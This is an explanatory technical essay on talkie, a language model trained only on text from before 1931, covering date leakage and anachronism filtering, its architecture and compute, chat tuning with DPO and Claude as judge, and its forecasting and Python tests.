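The simplest way for later text to get into the corpus is through a wrong date in the catalogue. Kocur checked 3,978 documents from the Internet Archive against the archive's own records and found that 13 were scans of modern editions still in copyright, none of which had been identified from the date field.

Periodicals are especially hard to date. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that library records for them tend to give the lifespan of the whole publication instead of the date of a particular volume. If a journal started in 1880 and was still running in 1950, a program that reads only the first date will date every volume to 1880. Cargnelutti and colleagues therefore left such dates out of their count. Between these and the missing or incomplete dates, they couldn't date 32% of Harvard's collection from the catalogue. talkie's developers could have thrown out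 everything without a firm date, as Constantin did, but at their scale they would have lost an enormous amount of text.

A correct date doesn't guarantee old text either, because later editors add to old books. The Decoder gives the example of a book from 1925 that gains a new preface in a 1960 edition. Added footnotes can also bring in later facts. A library may also file a modern translation under the original author's period. After the cleaning, Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright among the older Polish literature.

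Libraries and scanning companies also add their own text. *A Language Model from 1913*, the paper on TypewriterLM, lists ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, and describes an attempt to remove them all with rules. A library stamp won't teach a model about later events such as the Second World War, but it is still text that no reader in 1913 could have seen on the page.

### The anachronism filter

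To catch documents with the wrong date, talkie's developers built a "document-level n-gram-based anachronism classifier". An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "New Deal" is a 2-gram. "Document-level" means that the program scores each document as a whole, then keeps or discards all of it. The developers have not published the details, but a simple classifier of this kind could work as follows.

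It starts with two collections of text, one reliably old and one modern. For each n-gram $g$, the program counts how often it appears per million words in each collection and turns the ratio into a weight:

$$w(g) = \log_2 \frac{\text{frequency in modern text}}{\text{frequency in old text}}$$

A phrase that is equally common in both gets a weight of 0. A positive weight points to a modern document and a negative one to an old document. With some invented frequencies, the weights might look like this:

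| Phrase | Per million words, old text | Per million words, modern text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| wireless telegraphy | 16 | 1 | −4 |
| President Roosevelt | 20 | 40 | +1 |
| New Deal | 0.5 | 16 | +5 |
| United Nations | 0.1 | 51.2 | +9 |

"President Roosevelt" has a low weight because Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909, so the phrase is common in text from before 1931. "New deal" also appears in such text, for instance in books about card games.

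The program then adds up the weights of all the phrases in a document and divides by its length, so that long books don't get high scores just for being long. Suppose the limit is 2 points per thousand words, and a thousand-word magazine article from 1936 mentions the New Deal three times, President Roosevelt twice and wireless telegraphy once. It scores $15 + 2 - 4 = 13$, so the program throws it out.

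For example, a 100,000-word edition of a 1910 novel might include a 1,000-word introduction from 1960 that mentions the United Nations twice and the New Deal three times, which adds up to 33 points. On its own, the introduction would be far over the limit. But if the novel adds no points, the whole book scores only 0.33 per thousand words, so it stays in the corpus, introduction included. Scoring each page separately would catch this case but cause many more false alarms, because a single page contains so little evidence.

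Other documents get through because they contain hardly any telltale phrases. A gardening manual from 1938 may read like one from 1928. Bad OCR can also hide a phrase, since `Uuited Natious` doesn't match anything on the list. Documents published closer to the cutoff are harder to detect because the language had changed very little by 1932.

Lowering the limit would catch more of these documents, but it would also delete genuine ones. False alarms in Kocur's work included a notice about a 1908 loan with repayment dates up to 1968, a 1905 comic story set in 1953, and an encyclopedia that appeared to mention 1989 because the OCR software had misread 1289. Kocur therefore removed a document if it contained a word like "Gestapo", but counted late dates only if there were several of them and the spelling also looked modern.

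Even after this fairly careful work, which included reading doubtful cases by hand, Kocur identified 90 documents that were certainly too late, or 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every text from the same library that might be too late gives an upper bound of 0.38%. If 0.04% of talkie's 260 billion tokens were too late, that would be about 100 million tokens, or some 450 books of the average length in Harvard's collection. Levine and colleagues give no such estimate for talkie. *A Language Model from 1913* later checked for late text by testing what the models could recall about events after their cutoffs.

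### The leaks in talkie

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their filter was imperfect. In an example they print, talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he signed. Its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, gave his term as 1933 to 1937, and listed three laws of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression.

It isn't clear which version of talkie generated this. The announcement's main text uses the example to show what an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned. The caption attributes it to the released model, talkie-1930-13b, and *A Language Model from 1913* does too. This matters little for whether the released model has a leak, because the main text describes the 13-billion-parameter model as "additionally" aware of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which implies that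 it had also learned about Roosevelt's presidency.

The answer dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though both are from 1933, and omits the Social Security Act of 1935, probably the most important of Roosevelt's laws up to then. The years it gives, 1933 to 1937, cover only his first term, whereas a book written after the war would normally have him in office until 1945. This would fit a model trained on a few articles from the mid-1930s, but a small model with poor recall could make the same mistakes after training on later sources.

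An n-gram filter would also probably miss the Roosevelt leak, because old newspapers often mentioned both the earlier President Roosevelt and Franklin himself, who ran for vice president in 1920 and became governor of New York in 1929. The filter is less likely to have missed articles about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which are full of phrases that hardly anyone used before 1931. Those leaks seem more likely to have come from introductions and footnotes in reprinted books.

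Willison points out that modern facts could also have entered the chat model through the Claude models that helped train it. Levine and colleagues attribute the Roosevelt answer to the filtering of the pretraining corpus. But the answer is a reply to a question, so it presumably came from a version with conversational training. Testing the base model on the same facts would be a better way to tell whether they came from the corpus or from later training.

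These leaks weaken the claim, in the same announcement, that vintage models are "contamination-free by construction". That claim describes the corpus the developers intended to build. They had to enforce the date cutoff with library catalogues and a statistical filter, both of which make mistakes, so the cutoff makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out.

The filter also protects some tests from contamination better than others. A 2021 document with solutions to the Python problems would be full of words like "website" and "software", so it would be among the easiest for an anachronism filter to catch. A forecasting test would naturally start with the years just after 1930, and documents from those years are the hardest to tell apart from pre-1931 ones. If talkie assigns a high probability to a description of a 1934 event, it may have extrapolated from the 1920s, or its training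 data may include a newspaper from 1934.

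## Training the model and teaching it to converse

Levine and colleagues pretrained talkie on the filtered corpus and then trained it further in conversation, as is done with most chatbots. The pretraining followed a fairly standard design. Teaching the model to converse was harder because the usual training material for chatbots is modern.

### The architecture

The team released talkie's parameters as raw files, with its own code to run them. Volunteers have since converted the files to work with common software, and their notes describe the model's design. The Hugging Face user xiaoningwang built on an AI agent's conversion and reports that the converted model's five most probable next tokens matched the original's on four test prompts.

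talkie is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes that list through 40 layers, each of which alters it in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. In "the captain lowered his telescope", for example, it can connect "his" with "captain". Each layer has 40 attention heads, which do this side by side. The second step, the feed-forward step, handles each token separately and has 13,696 small units, or neurons, per layer. That makes about 548,000 neurons in the whole model. Breen, in *Talkie Persona Library*, a website where visitors can read what talkie writes when he turns single neurons up or down, gives the same counts.

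The size of the released file offers a check on these dimensions. The attention step in each layer needs four tables of 5,120 by 5,120 parameters, and the feed-forward step needs three of 5,120 by 13,696. Two more tables convert tokens into lists of numbers at the start and lists into probabilities at the end:

$$40 \times (4 \times 5120^2 + 3 \times 5120 \times 13696) + 2 \times 65536 \times 5120 \approx 13.28 \text{ billion}$$

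At four bytes per parameter, that comes to 53.1 gigabytes, which is the size Willison lists for the base model.

A few details are less standard. warshanks notes in *Talkie 1930 13B Instruct* that the model multiplies the result of each step by an adjustable factor before adding it to the running list. The 40 layers have two steps each, which makes 80 additions, and the numbers could grow very large without some restraint. The factors start at $1/\sqrt{80}$, about 0.11. At that value, if the 80 results were independent and equally large, their scaled sum would be about as large as a single unscaled result. Each layer can also draw on the token's original list of numbers through a factor that starts at zero, so this shortcut has no effect until training changes the factor. These details are unrelated to the 1930 cutoff, and the modern twin has the same design.

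The context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. warshanks and xiaoningwang give this figure for talkie, and xlr8harder, in *talkie-web-13b-base-tf*, gives it for the twin. But agaralon, in *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, sets the limit at 4,096. Both settings can run because talkie calculates each token's position from a formula that has no maximum position, though the model may not work well at the longer setting. The lower figure is safer, and at that setting the model can no longer use the start of a conversation that runs past a few pages.

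talkie's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. Its developers start with single bytes and repeatedly join the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the". The base model's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, one of which marks the end of a document. The chat model has four more, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends and where any general instructions go.

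According to its code repository, talkie needs a graphics card with at least 28 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have. warshanks therefore made compressed versions as small as 7 gigabytes, but found that the simplest 4-bit compression made the model repeat itself in long replies. agaralon warns that the uncompressed base model can also get stuck repeating one token if the software always picks the most probable next token. An odd reply from talkie may therefore come from how someone ran it.

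### Computation and the ratio of 20

The rule of thumb of six FLOPs per parameter per token comes from adding up the two halves of each training step. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

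$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (260 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOPs}$$

The rule ignores some of the arithmetic in the attention step, but with a context of 2,048 tokens this adds only a few percent.

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can do about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOPs per second if it runs at 40% of its top speed. One chip would need about 14,000 hours, or a little over a year and a half, and 100 chips would need about six days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Underwood and colleagues' cost figure for GPT-1914, the run would cost about $28,000. This rough estimate leaves out the twin, the OCR experiments and any failed attempts, but it suggests that collecting and cleaning the text was a bigger obstacle than paying for the final run.

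talkie has 260 billion training tokens and 13 billion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter. The number comes from a well-known result. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with far fewer tokens than that hasn't learned as much as its size allows, while one with far more would have done better with extra parameters instead.

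By this rule, talkie's developers got about the best base model they could from their computation. The rule also gives 13 billion parameters as the best size for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, each used once. But Hoffmann and colleagues worked with modern text, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters may be different for old text full of scanning errors.

Companies often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than talkie, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That took around 35 times as much computation as talkie. A modern chatbot of talkie's size would therefore probably do better on most tasks even if both had learned from text of the same period. The twin, trained on 260 billion tokens of web text, is a much fairer comparison.

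### Why ordinary chat data would spoil the experiment

Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on large, downloadable collections of requests and replies. Levine and colleagues decided against this because it would "bake in anachronistic knowledge, style, and expectations" of what a chat assistant should be like.

The most obvious problem is that a typical collection includes questions about smartphones and computer code, so a model trained on the answers would learn facts from after 1930. A filter could remove many of those questions, but it would be less effective at removing modern style. A modern answer to "How do I remove an ink stain?" might contain no facts from after 1930 but still have a cheerful opening, five bullet points and an offer of further help.

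The expectations are even harder to filter out because almost every example contains them. In modern chat data, a patient, neutral assistant answers any question from anyone. A household manual from 1900 also gives advice, but it may prescribe what a respectable person does and be written with little patience for those who do otherwise.

A fairly small amount of such data could spoil the model's period style. Underwood and colleagues needed only about 2,000 examples to give a modern model a period style, and there is no obvious reason why the reverse wouldn't work.

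### Stage one: old reference books

talkie's developers therefore made their own examples from old books with a regular structure. Besides etiquette manuals and cookbooks, they used letter-writing manuals, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The announcement shows the title pages of four of the books, including *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* of 1859 and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* of 1914, a book of practical recipes.

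The regular structure helps because such a book is already close to a list of questions and answers. A dictionary entry answers the question of what a word means, and a recipe the question of how to make the dish. Levine and colleagues don't print any of their pairs, so the following example is invented. A letter-writing manual might have the heading "To a Landlord, Requesting Time", followed by a letter that begins "Sir, I regret that I shall be unable to meet the quarter's rent upon the day it falls due." The instruction could be "Write a letter to my landlord asking for more time to pay the rent", and the response would be the letter.

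The team then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, except that developers usually count only the errors in the response. The model learns to answer an instruction instead of writing more instructions. The four new markers in the vocabulary show where the user's request ends and the model's reply should begin.

This stage is the most authentic part of the process because its responses come from old books. However, it is unclear from the announcement whether a person, a simple template or a modern language model turned headings like "Requesting Time" into instructions. If a modern model did, the users' requests in the training data would sound modern while the replies sounded old. That might help, since talkie's users write modern English.

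Reference books also leave out much of what people do with a chatbot. A cookbook has no examples of someone asking a follow-up question or pasting in a page of text to be summarized. A model with only this training could give a recipe for seed cake but might not respond sensibly if the user replied that they had no caraway seeds.

### Stage two: direct preference optimization

To improve talkie's ability to follow instructions, the team generated artificial prompts for tasks such as summarising documents, answering direct requests for information, and continuing a conversation coherently over several turns. talkie answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. The team used these judgements to train talkie by online direct preference optimization (online DPO).

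Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler way of training a model on preferences. It starts from the assumption that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x, y)$. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a judge is to pick the better one:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

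The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

The older method first trains a separate model to estimate the scores. It then trains the chatbot to earn high ones, with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this problem has an exact solution. The ideal chatbot $\pi^*$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and makes each answer more or less probable according to its score:

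$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to calculate, since it involves every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply, and no separate scoring model is necessary. Putting the difference into the first formula, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

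$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The terms are as follows:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the judge preferred, and $y_l$ the one it rejected.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer. $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
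- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since then.
- $\beta$ sets how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy. A high value means that a small change in probability is enough to satisfy the loss.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose some training then makes the preferred answer four times as probable as it was and the rejected answer half as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is $0.1 \times (\log 4 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

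This is the standard form. Levine and colleagues don't give their own settings, the number of prompts or the instructions they gave the judge.

The original version of DPO takes its pairs from a fixed collection, while the online version takes them from the model itself as it trains. talkie answers a prompt several times, the judge compares the answers, training adjusts the model, and the adjusted model writes the next answers. This matters more for a vintage model than for most others, because a ready-made collection would consist largely of modern text. Here talkie wrote every answer it trained on, and Claude only chose between them. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so it's a very slow way to pass on facts about the world after 1930.

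Claude's judging could also bring modern knowledge into talkie's answers less directly, even if Claude wrote none of the text. talkie's corpus had some leaks, as its answer about Roosevelt's laws showed. Suppose someone asks about the 1930s, and one answer contains a true fact from a leaked document while the other makes a wrong guess. A judge with modern knowledge may well reward the true one. Training would then make leaked facts more likely to appear in talkie's answers.

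During this stage, talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The team tested it on prompts kept out of training, so talkie can't have improved its ratings by memorising good answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both guided the training and gave the ratings, so some of the gain may reflect talkie learning to match that model's preferences. Ratings by people or an unrelated model would have been stronger evidence. Even at face value, 3.4 is a middling score. In September 2026, *Chronologic* reported that the chat model still had trouble with complicated questions, including ones that only required filling a gap in a passage.

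### Stage three: conversations with Claude

The last stage dealt with what Levine and colleagues call "persistent rough edges" in conversation. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, hold conversations of several turns with talkie. They then discarded the poorer conversations and fine-tuned talkie on the rest, a technique known as rejection sampling. If talkie loses track of the conversation seven times out of ten, training on the other three can still help it do so less often.

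As Underwood and colleagues had warned, someone has to invent such conversations, and here Claude wrote the modern half. This put modern prose directly into the training examples, which the second stage had avoided. How much this matters depends on which errors the team counted during training. If it counted only those in talkie's turns, as is usual, talkie learned to reply to Claude without learning to write like it. The team didn't specify in its announcement which errors it counted or how it chose which conversations to keep.

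The announcement describes the chat model as made "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". This is true in that training used no ready-made collections of such data. It is harder to accept for the third stage, which used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Those conversations are chat transcripts, and a modern model wrote half of each one.

### Modern manners from a modern judge

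Willison's objection that the chat model isn't entirely pure was about licensing as much as history. Levine and colleagues raise the historical problem themselves, writing that training with feedback from AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". For example, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version came out of this training "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of short points common on the web.

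A model without web text in its corpus could still pick up a habit from the web. Its corpus did contain lists, in recipe books for example, so a small share of its answers would have been lists anyway. If the judge rated those even slightly higher, training made them more common. The next round then had more lists to choose from, and after enough rounds most answers could be lists. Selective breeding works the same way, as when breeders produce short-legged dogs by repeatedly choosing the puppies with the shortest legs.

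The team evidently noticed the lists, which are easy to spot. A judge could just as well favour answers that are balanced, polite or careful not to offend, and these habits would be much harder to detect in a model trained on texts from before 1931. Someone who finds talkie surprisingly even-handed about a 1920s political dispute can't be sure whether that comes from the newspapers of the time or from Claude.

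The tuning doesn't seem to have taught talkie much about the modern world. *A Language Model from 1913*, whose own model had deliberately light tuning to keep its language historical, gives the bits per byte for both versions of talkie:

| Version of talkie | Text from before the cutoff | Text from after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Chat model | 1.320 | 1.870 | 1.42 |

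After chat training, older and later texts were both about 16% more surprising to the model, and the ratio between them hardly changed. If the model had learned a lot about later events from Claude, later text should have become less surprising relative to older text. The general rise is probably a side effect of turning a model that continues documents into one that answers questions. An average like this could easily miss a few dozen leaked facts, and it doesn't measure manners.

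The evidence is mixed on whether the chat model picked up the manners of a modern assistant. *Chronologic* found that every model it tested, including talkie, showed at least some of a style that language models share, though it didn't test whether Claude's judging was responsible. But Breen notes that the chat model, when asked who it is, normally answers as a historical person or a member of some profession. A model that had fully absorbed the modern idea of a chat assistant would presumably introduce itself as one.

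To fix this, Levine and colleagues plan to use vintage base models as the judges. They hope this will eventually give them a "fully bootstrapped era-appropriate" process, in which both the answers and the standards for judging them come from old text. The plan resembles Evans's idea of using a weak vintage model to help train a better one.

Using a base model as a judge is difficult because it doesn't follow instructions. Someone would have to phrase the comparison as a document for it to continue, perhaps a schoolmaster's report on two pupils' essays. The judge must also be able to recognise a good answer. Since talkie scores only 3.4 out of 5 for following instructions, its base model may not reliably detect when another model has failed to follow them. This is presumably why the team links the idea to larger models. A vintage judge might also favour pompous answers or the prejudices of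 its period, though that could be useful to a historian.

Even with a different judge, the training would still include the artificial prompts and Claude's half of the conversations. The wish for a machine that answers strangers' questions is also modern, and the people designing the training would have it whichever model did the judging.

### The larger models

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a "GPT-3-level" model, which they hoped to release that summer. They expected the enlarged corpus of over a trillion tokens to be enough to train a "GPT-3.5 level" model, similar in ability to the original ChatGPT of 2022.

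On the day of the release, the writer Sloan (2026) wondered in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* whether even the first of these was possible, suspecting that the team had already used most of the available text. Text may not be the obstacle, though, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, only slightly more than talkie had. The big difference was GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which brought the computation to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, some 15 times talkie's.

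At 20 tokens per parameter, that much computation would suit a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which is close to the size of the corpus the team thinks it can build. Such a model should outperform GPT-3 with the same computation, provided the old text is as good to learn from as GPT-3's was, which bad OCR makes doubtful for now.

Matching GPT-3.5 is a more ambitious goal than the token count suggests. The original ChatGPT owed much of its conversational ability to training on human feedback, and talkie's developers are still looking for a period substitute. ChatGPT's training data also included a large amount of computer code, which has no equivalent in the text of 1930. A vintage model could perhaps match ChatGPT at explaining a poem or summarising a speech, but it is unlikely to do so at programming.

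As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the team has released a larger talkie model.

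## The tests published at release

The April announcement reports three experiments. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising later events are to talkie, tested whether vintage models can learn to program from a few examples, and compared talkie with its modern twin on standard tests. They describe the first two as early attempts and give most results as charts without exact figures.

### Surprise at later events

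"On This Day", a feature on the New York Times website, briefly describes historical events for each calendar date. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 of these descriptions, calculated talkie's loss on each one in bits per byte, and averaged the results by decade. Their chart of these averages runs from the 1840s to the 2000s, so each decade has about 290 events on average.

The average surprise rises after the 1930 cutoff, most in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Levine and colleagues offer this as an example of how to evaluate a model's ability to predict the future. They want to extend the test to measure how forecasting improves with model size and gets worse for more distant events.

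On that reading, it makes sense that the surprise in the chart grows at first and then stops growing. A well-informed person in 1930 could have guessed something about the next ten years, much less about the 1950s, and practically nothing about the 1970s.

### Calcifer Computing's method

The idea for the test came from Calcifer Computing's work on "temporal language models". *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes the first of these, TLM-1. It is similar to BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. TLM-1 also learns to work out a document's publication date. It uses special tokens that stand for dates in both tasks.

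This makes it possible to keep a sentence the same and change only the date. For example, someone could hide a word in a sentence about telephones and compare the model's guesses for an early date and a late one. Duderstadt and Helm report that TLM-1 picks up trends in contemporary American English and detects words whose meaning has changed. Its internal representations of the dates also lie along a curve in chronological order, which they take as evidence that it has learned how language changes over time.

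They query the model with a Bayesian method designed to separate real change over time from several sources of anachronism. Bayes' rule shows how a separation of this kind can work. For a text $x$ and a date $t$,

$$\frac{P(x \mid t)}{P(x)} = \frac{P(t \mid x)}{P(t)}$$

The left side is how much more probable the text is at that date than on average over all dates. The right side is how much more probable the date becomes given the text. If the documents are spread evenly over ten years, each year starts with a probability of 10%. If the model then gives 2020 a probability of 40% after reading a sentence, that sentence is four times as probable in 2020 as it is on average. A rare surname lowers both $P(x \mid t)$ and $P(x)$, so much of its effect cancels.

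For the talkie test, Levine and colleagues adopted the general idea of using a model's probabilities to study change over time, but not the step that corrects for wording. talkie has no date tokens, and they compared different sentences about different events, so a rare surname still affects the score.

### Other reasons for the rise

A single name can change a description's score substantially. Suppose a 100-byte description takes talkie 120 bits to encode, or 1.2 bits per byte. Replacing a familiar name that takes 15 bits with an unfamiliar one that takes 45 raises the total to 150 bits and the score to 1.5 bits per byte, although the event itself may be no harder to foresee.

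Names could explain the whole shape of the chart. Many of the people who dominated the 1930s and 1940s, such as Churchill, Stalin and Gandhi, were already in the newspapers by 1930, but later figures such as Nikita Khrushchev and Neil Armstrong were not. As the older generation left public life, more and more descriptions would have contained names that were not in talkie's training texts, along with new usages like "satellite" in its modern sense. Names could also explain why the chart levels off, because a completely unfamiliar name is about equally hard to predict whether it comes from 1970 or 2005.

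Kocur found this effect of vocabulary in a test that used fourteen terms and no events. The test compared models trained on Polish text from before 1919 with modern Polish models, including one of matching size. The old-text models needed fewer bits per byte than the modern ones for words from the period, and more for words from after 1918.

Leakage of later text into the corpus is another problem, since it would make the 1930s and 1940s less surprising. It may partly explain the slow start of the rise, which looks most like foresight.

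The two halves of the chart also differ because talkie's training text describes many of the events before 1931, so the model can partly recall them, but it can't recall later events. Surprise would therefore rise after 1930 even in a model with no foresight. This makes the chart decent evidence that the cutoff mostly worked, but weak evidence about forecasting. The error bars don't resolve this, because they show how much each average might change with a different sample of events, and every sample would contain the same kinds of new names.

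The easiest control would be to run the same descriptions through the modern twin. If later events were also more surprising to the twin, the descriptions themselves would be harder to predict, perhaps because they contain more detail. The announcement doesn't include this comparison, but *A Language Model from 1913* later reported a similar test in which surprise stayed roughly flat for a modern model. A flat result rules out that explanation but doesn't resolve the problem of vocabulary, since the modern model's training data included the new names as well as the events.

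A better control would keep the words the same and change the outcome. "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany" contain the same three words. If the first has a surprisal of 40 bits and the second 43, the model assigns the first $2^3$, or eight, times the probability of the second. One pair would be weak evidence, because a model trained on reports of Germany's 1914 invasion of Belgium might assign a higher probability to almost any sentence in which Germany is the invader. But with several hundred pairs, researchers could count how often a model assigns the higher probability to what really happened. They could also compare the true date of an event with a false one, which would be closer to Calcifer's method.

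The plan to compare models of different sizes needs the same care. A larger model gives nearly all text a lower surprise score, including text about the future, so a lower score wouldn't by itself mean better forecasting. The difference in score between true and false versions of an event would be a more useful measure.

### Learning Python from examples

The second experiment tests whether a model that has never read about digital computers can write computer programs. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in Python. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, and Radford co-wrote that paper too.

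Each problem gives the first line of a function (a small self-contained program) and a description of what the function should do. The model has to write the rest. A computer runs the answer on test inputs, 7.7 per problem on average, and checks the outputs. This is fairer than comparing the answer with a reference solution, because a function can usually be written correctly in many ways.

talkie couldn't be expected to write Python from a description alone, so Levine and colleagues put some randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt before each problem. The model's parameters don't change when it reads them. It has to work out the rules of the language from the examples as it goes, which researchers call in-context learning. The prompt can't hold very many examples, because talkie's context length is only about 2,048 tokens. Code also uses up tokens quickly if the tokenizer comes from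 ordinary prose. Chen and colleagues cut the number of tokens by about 30% just by adding special ones for runs of spaces, which Python uses to lay out programs.

### What pass@100 measures

Levine and colleagues gave each model 100 chances at every problem and counted how many problems it solved at least once. This measure is called pass@100. In general, pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over all problems. Running exactly $k$ attempts would give an estimate that depends heavily on luck, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

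$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. For example, a model might make 5 attempts at a problem and get 2 right. There are 10 ways to choose 2 of the 5 attempts, and 3 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is $1 - 3/10$, or 70%. If the model never solves a second problem, its pass@2 there is 0, and its average for the two problems is 35%.

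Treating each attempt as having a 40% chance of success and calculating $1 - 0.6^2$ gives 64%, which is too low because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem. The announcement doesn't give the number for talkie.

Pass@100 is a sensible choice for detecting a very weak ability, because a model with 100 attempts can do well on a problem that it almost always gets wrong. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The measure is a poor guide to whether a model is useful, both for this reason and because a user would need a way to find a correct answer among the wrong ones.

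### How the models scored

The experiment compared vintage and modern models in pairs of the same design, with training compute ranging from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOPs. The modern models did far better throughout, as one would expect, since their web text contained code. The vintage models improved "slowly but steadily" with scale.

Even the modern models were not good at programming. The chart's scale ends at 25%, close to the pass@100 scores that Chen and colleagues reported for two models from 2021 whose training data was 8% code, GPT-Neo (21.3%) and GPT-J (27.7%). Chen and colleagues also tested GPT models of comparable sizes without special training on code, which scored close to 0% even with 100 attempts. These models had no solved examples in the prompt, though, so their scores aren't directly comparable with talkie's.

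According to Levine and colleagues, every correct program by a vintage model was either very simple, such as one line that adds two inputs, or a slightly changed copy of an example in the prompt. They add that the ability would have to improve a lot before it is notable. Sloan wrote on the day of the release that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without any trouble but talkie can't, "not really", although these tests only scratch the surface. The comparison favours the person a little, since they would presumably get a textbook and a computer to practise on, while talkie got a handful of examples and no feedback.

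### The decode_shift problem

The most impressive solution in the announcement is to a problem called `decode_shift`. The prompt contains a finished function, `encode_shift`, which encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model has to write the function that decodes it.

The finished function numbers the letters from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*. If $p$ is the number of a letter, the coded letter has the number

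$$(p + 5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet starts again after *z*. The letter *y* is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, the remainder is 3, and the coded letter is *d*. To decode it, one has to go back five places:

$$(p - 5) \bmod 26$$

For *d* this gives $-2$, which Python converts to 24, so the result is *y* again. The vintage model solved the problem by copying the line from `encode_shift` and changing only `ord(ch) + 5` to `ord(ch) - 5`.

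Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, meaning functions that undo each other. Their view has some support. An exact copy would have failed, and the line has nearly 80 characters, so there are about 7,000 possible single-character replacements. Almost all of these would break the program or give wrong answers. The model could also have learned the idea of undoing a step from its training texts, since algebra textbooks from before 1931 teach it and books on secret writing describe ciphers of exactly this type. If the model connected those with the word "decode" and applied them to a notation that was new to it, that would be real generalisation, even if the change was tiny.

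But the model may also have copied the line and made a lucky mistake. Plus and minus signs occur in similar places, so a model that copies imperfectly is more likely to confuse them than to type a random character. The line has only three such signs, so a model that copied it perfectly except for swapping one at random would be right a third of the time. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of making the right swap, the model would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues found that pass@100 scores are highest when the software chooses tokens more randomly, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Choosing tokens more randomly would also produce more accidental swaps.

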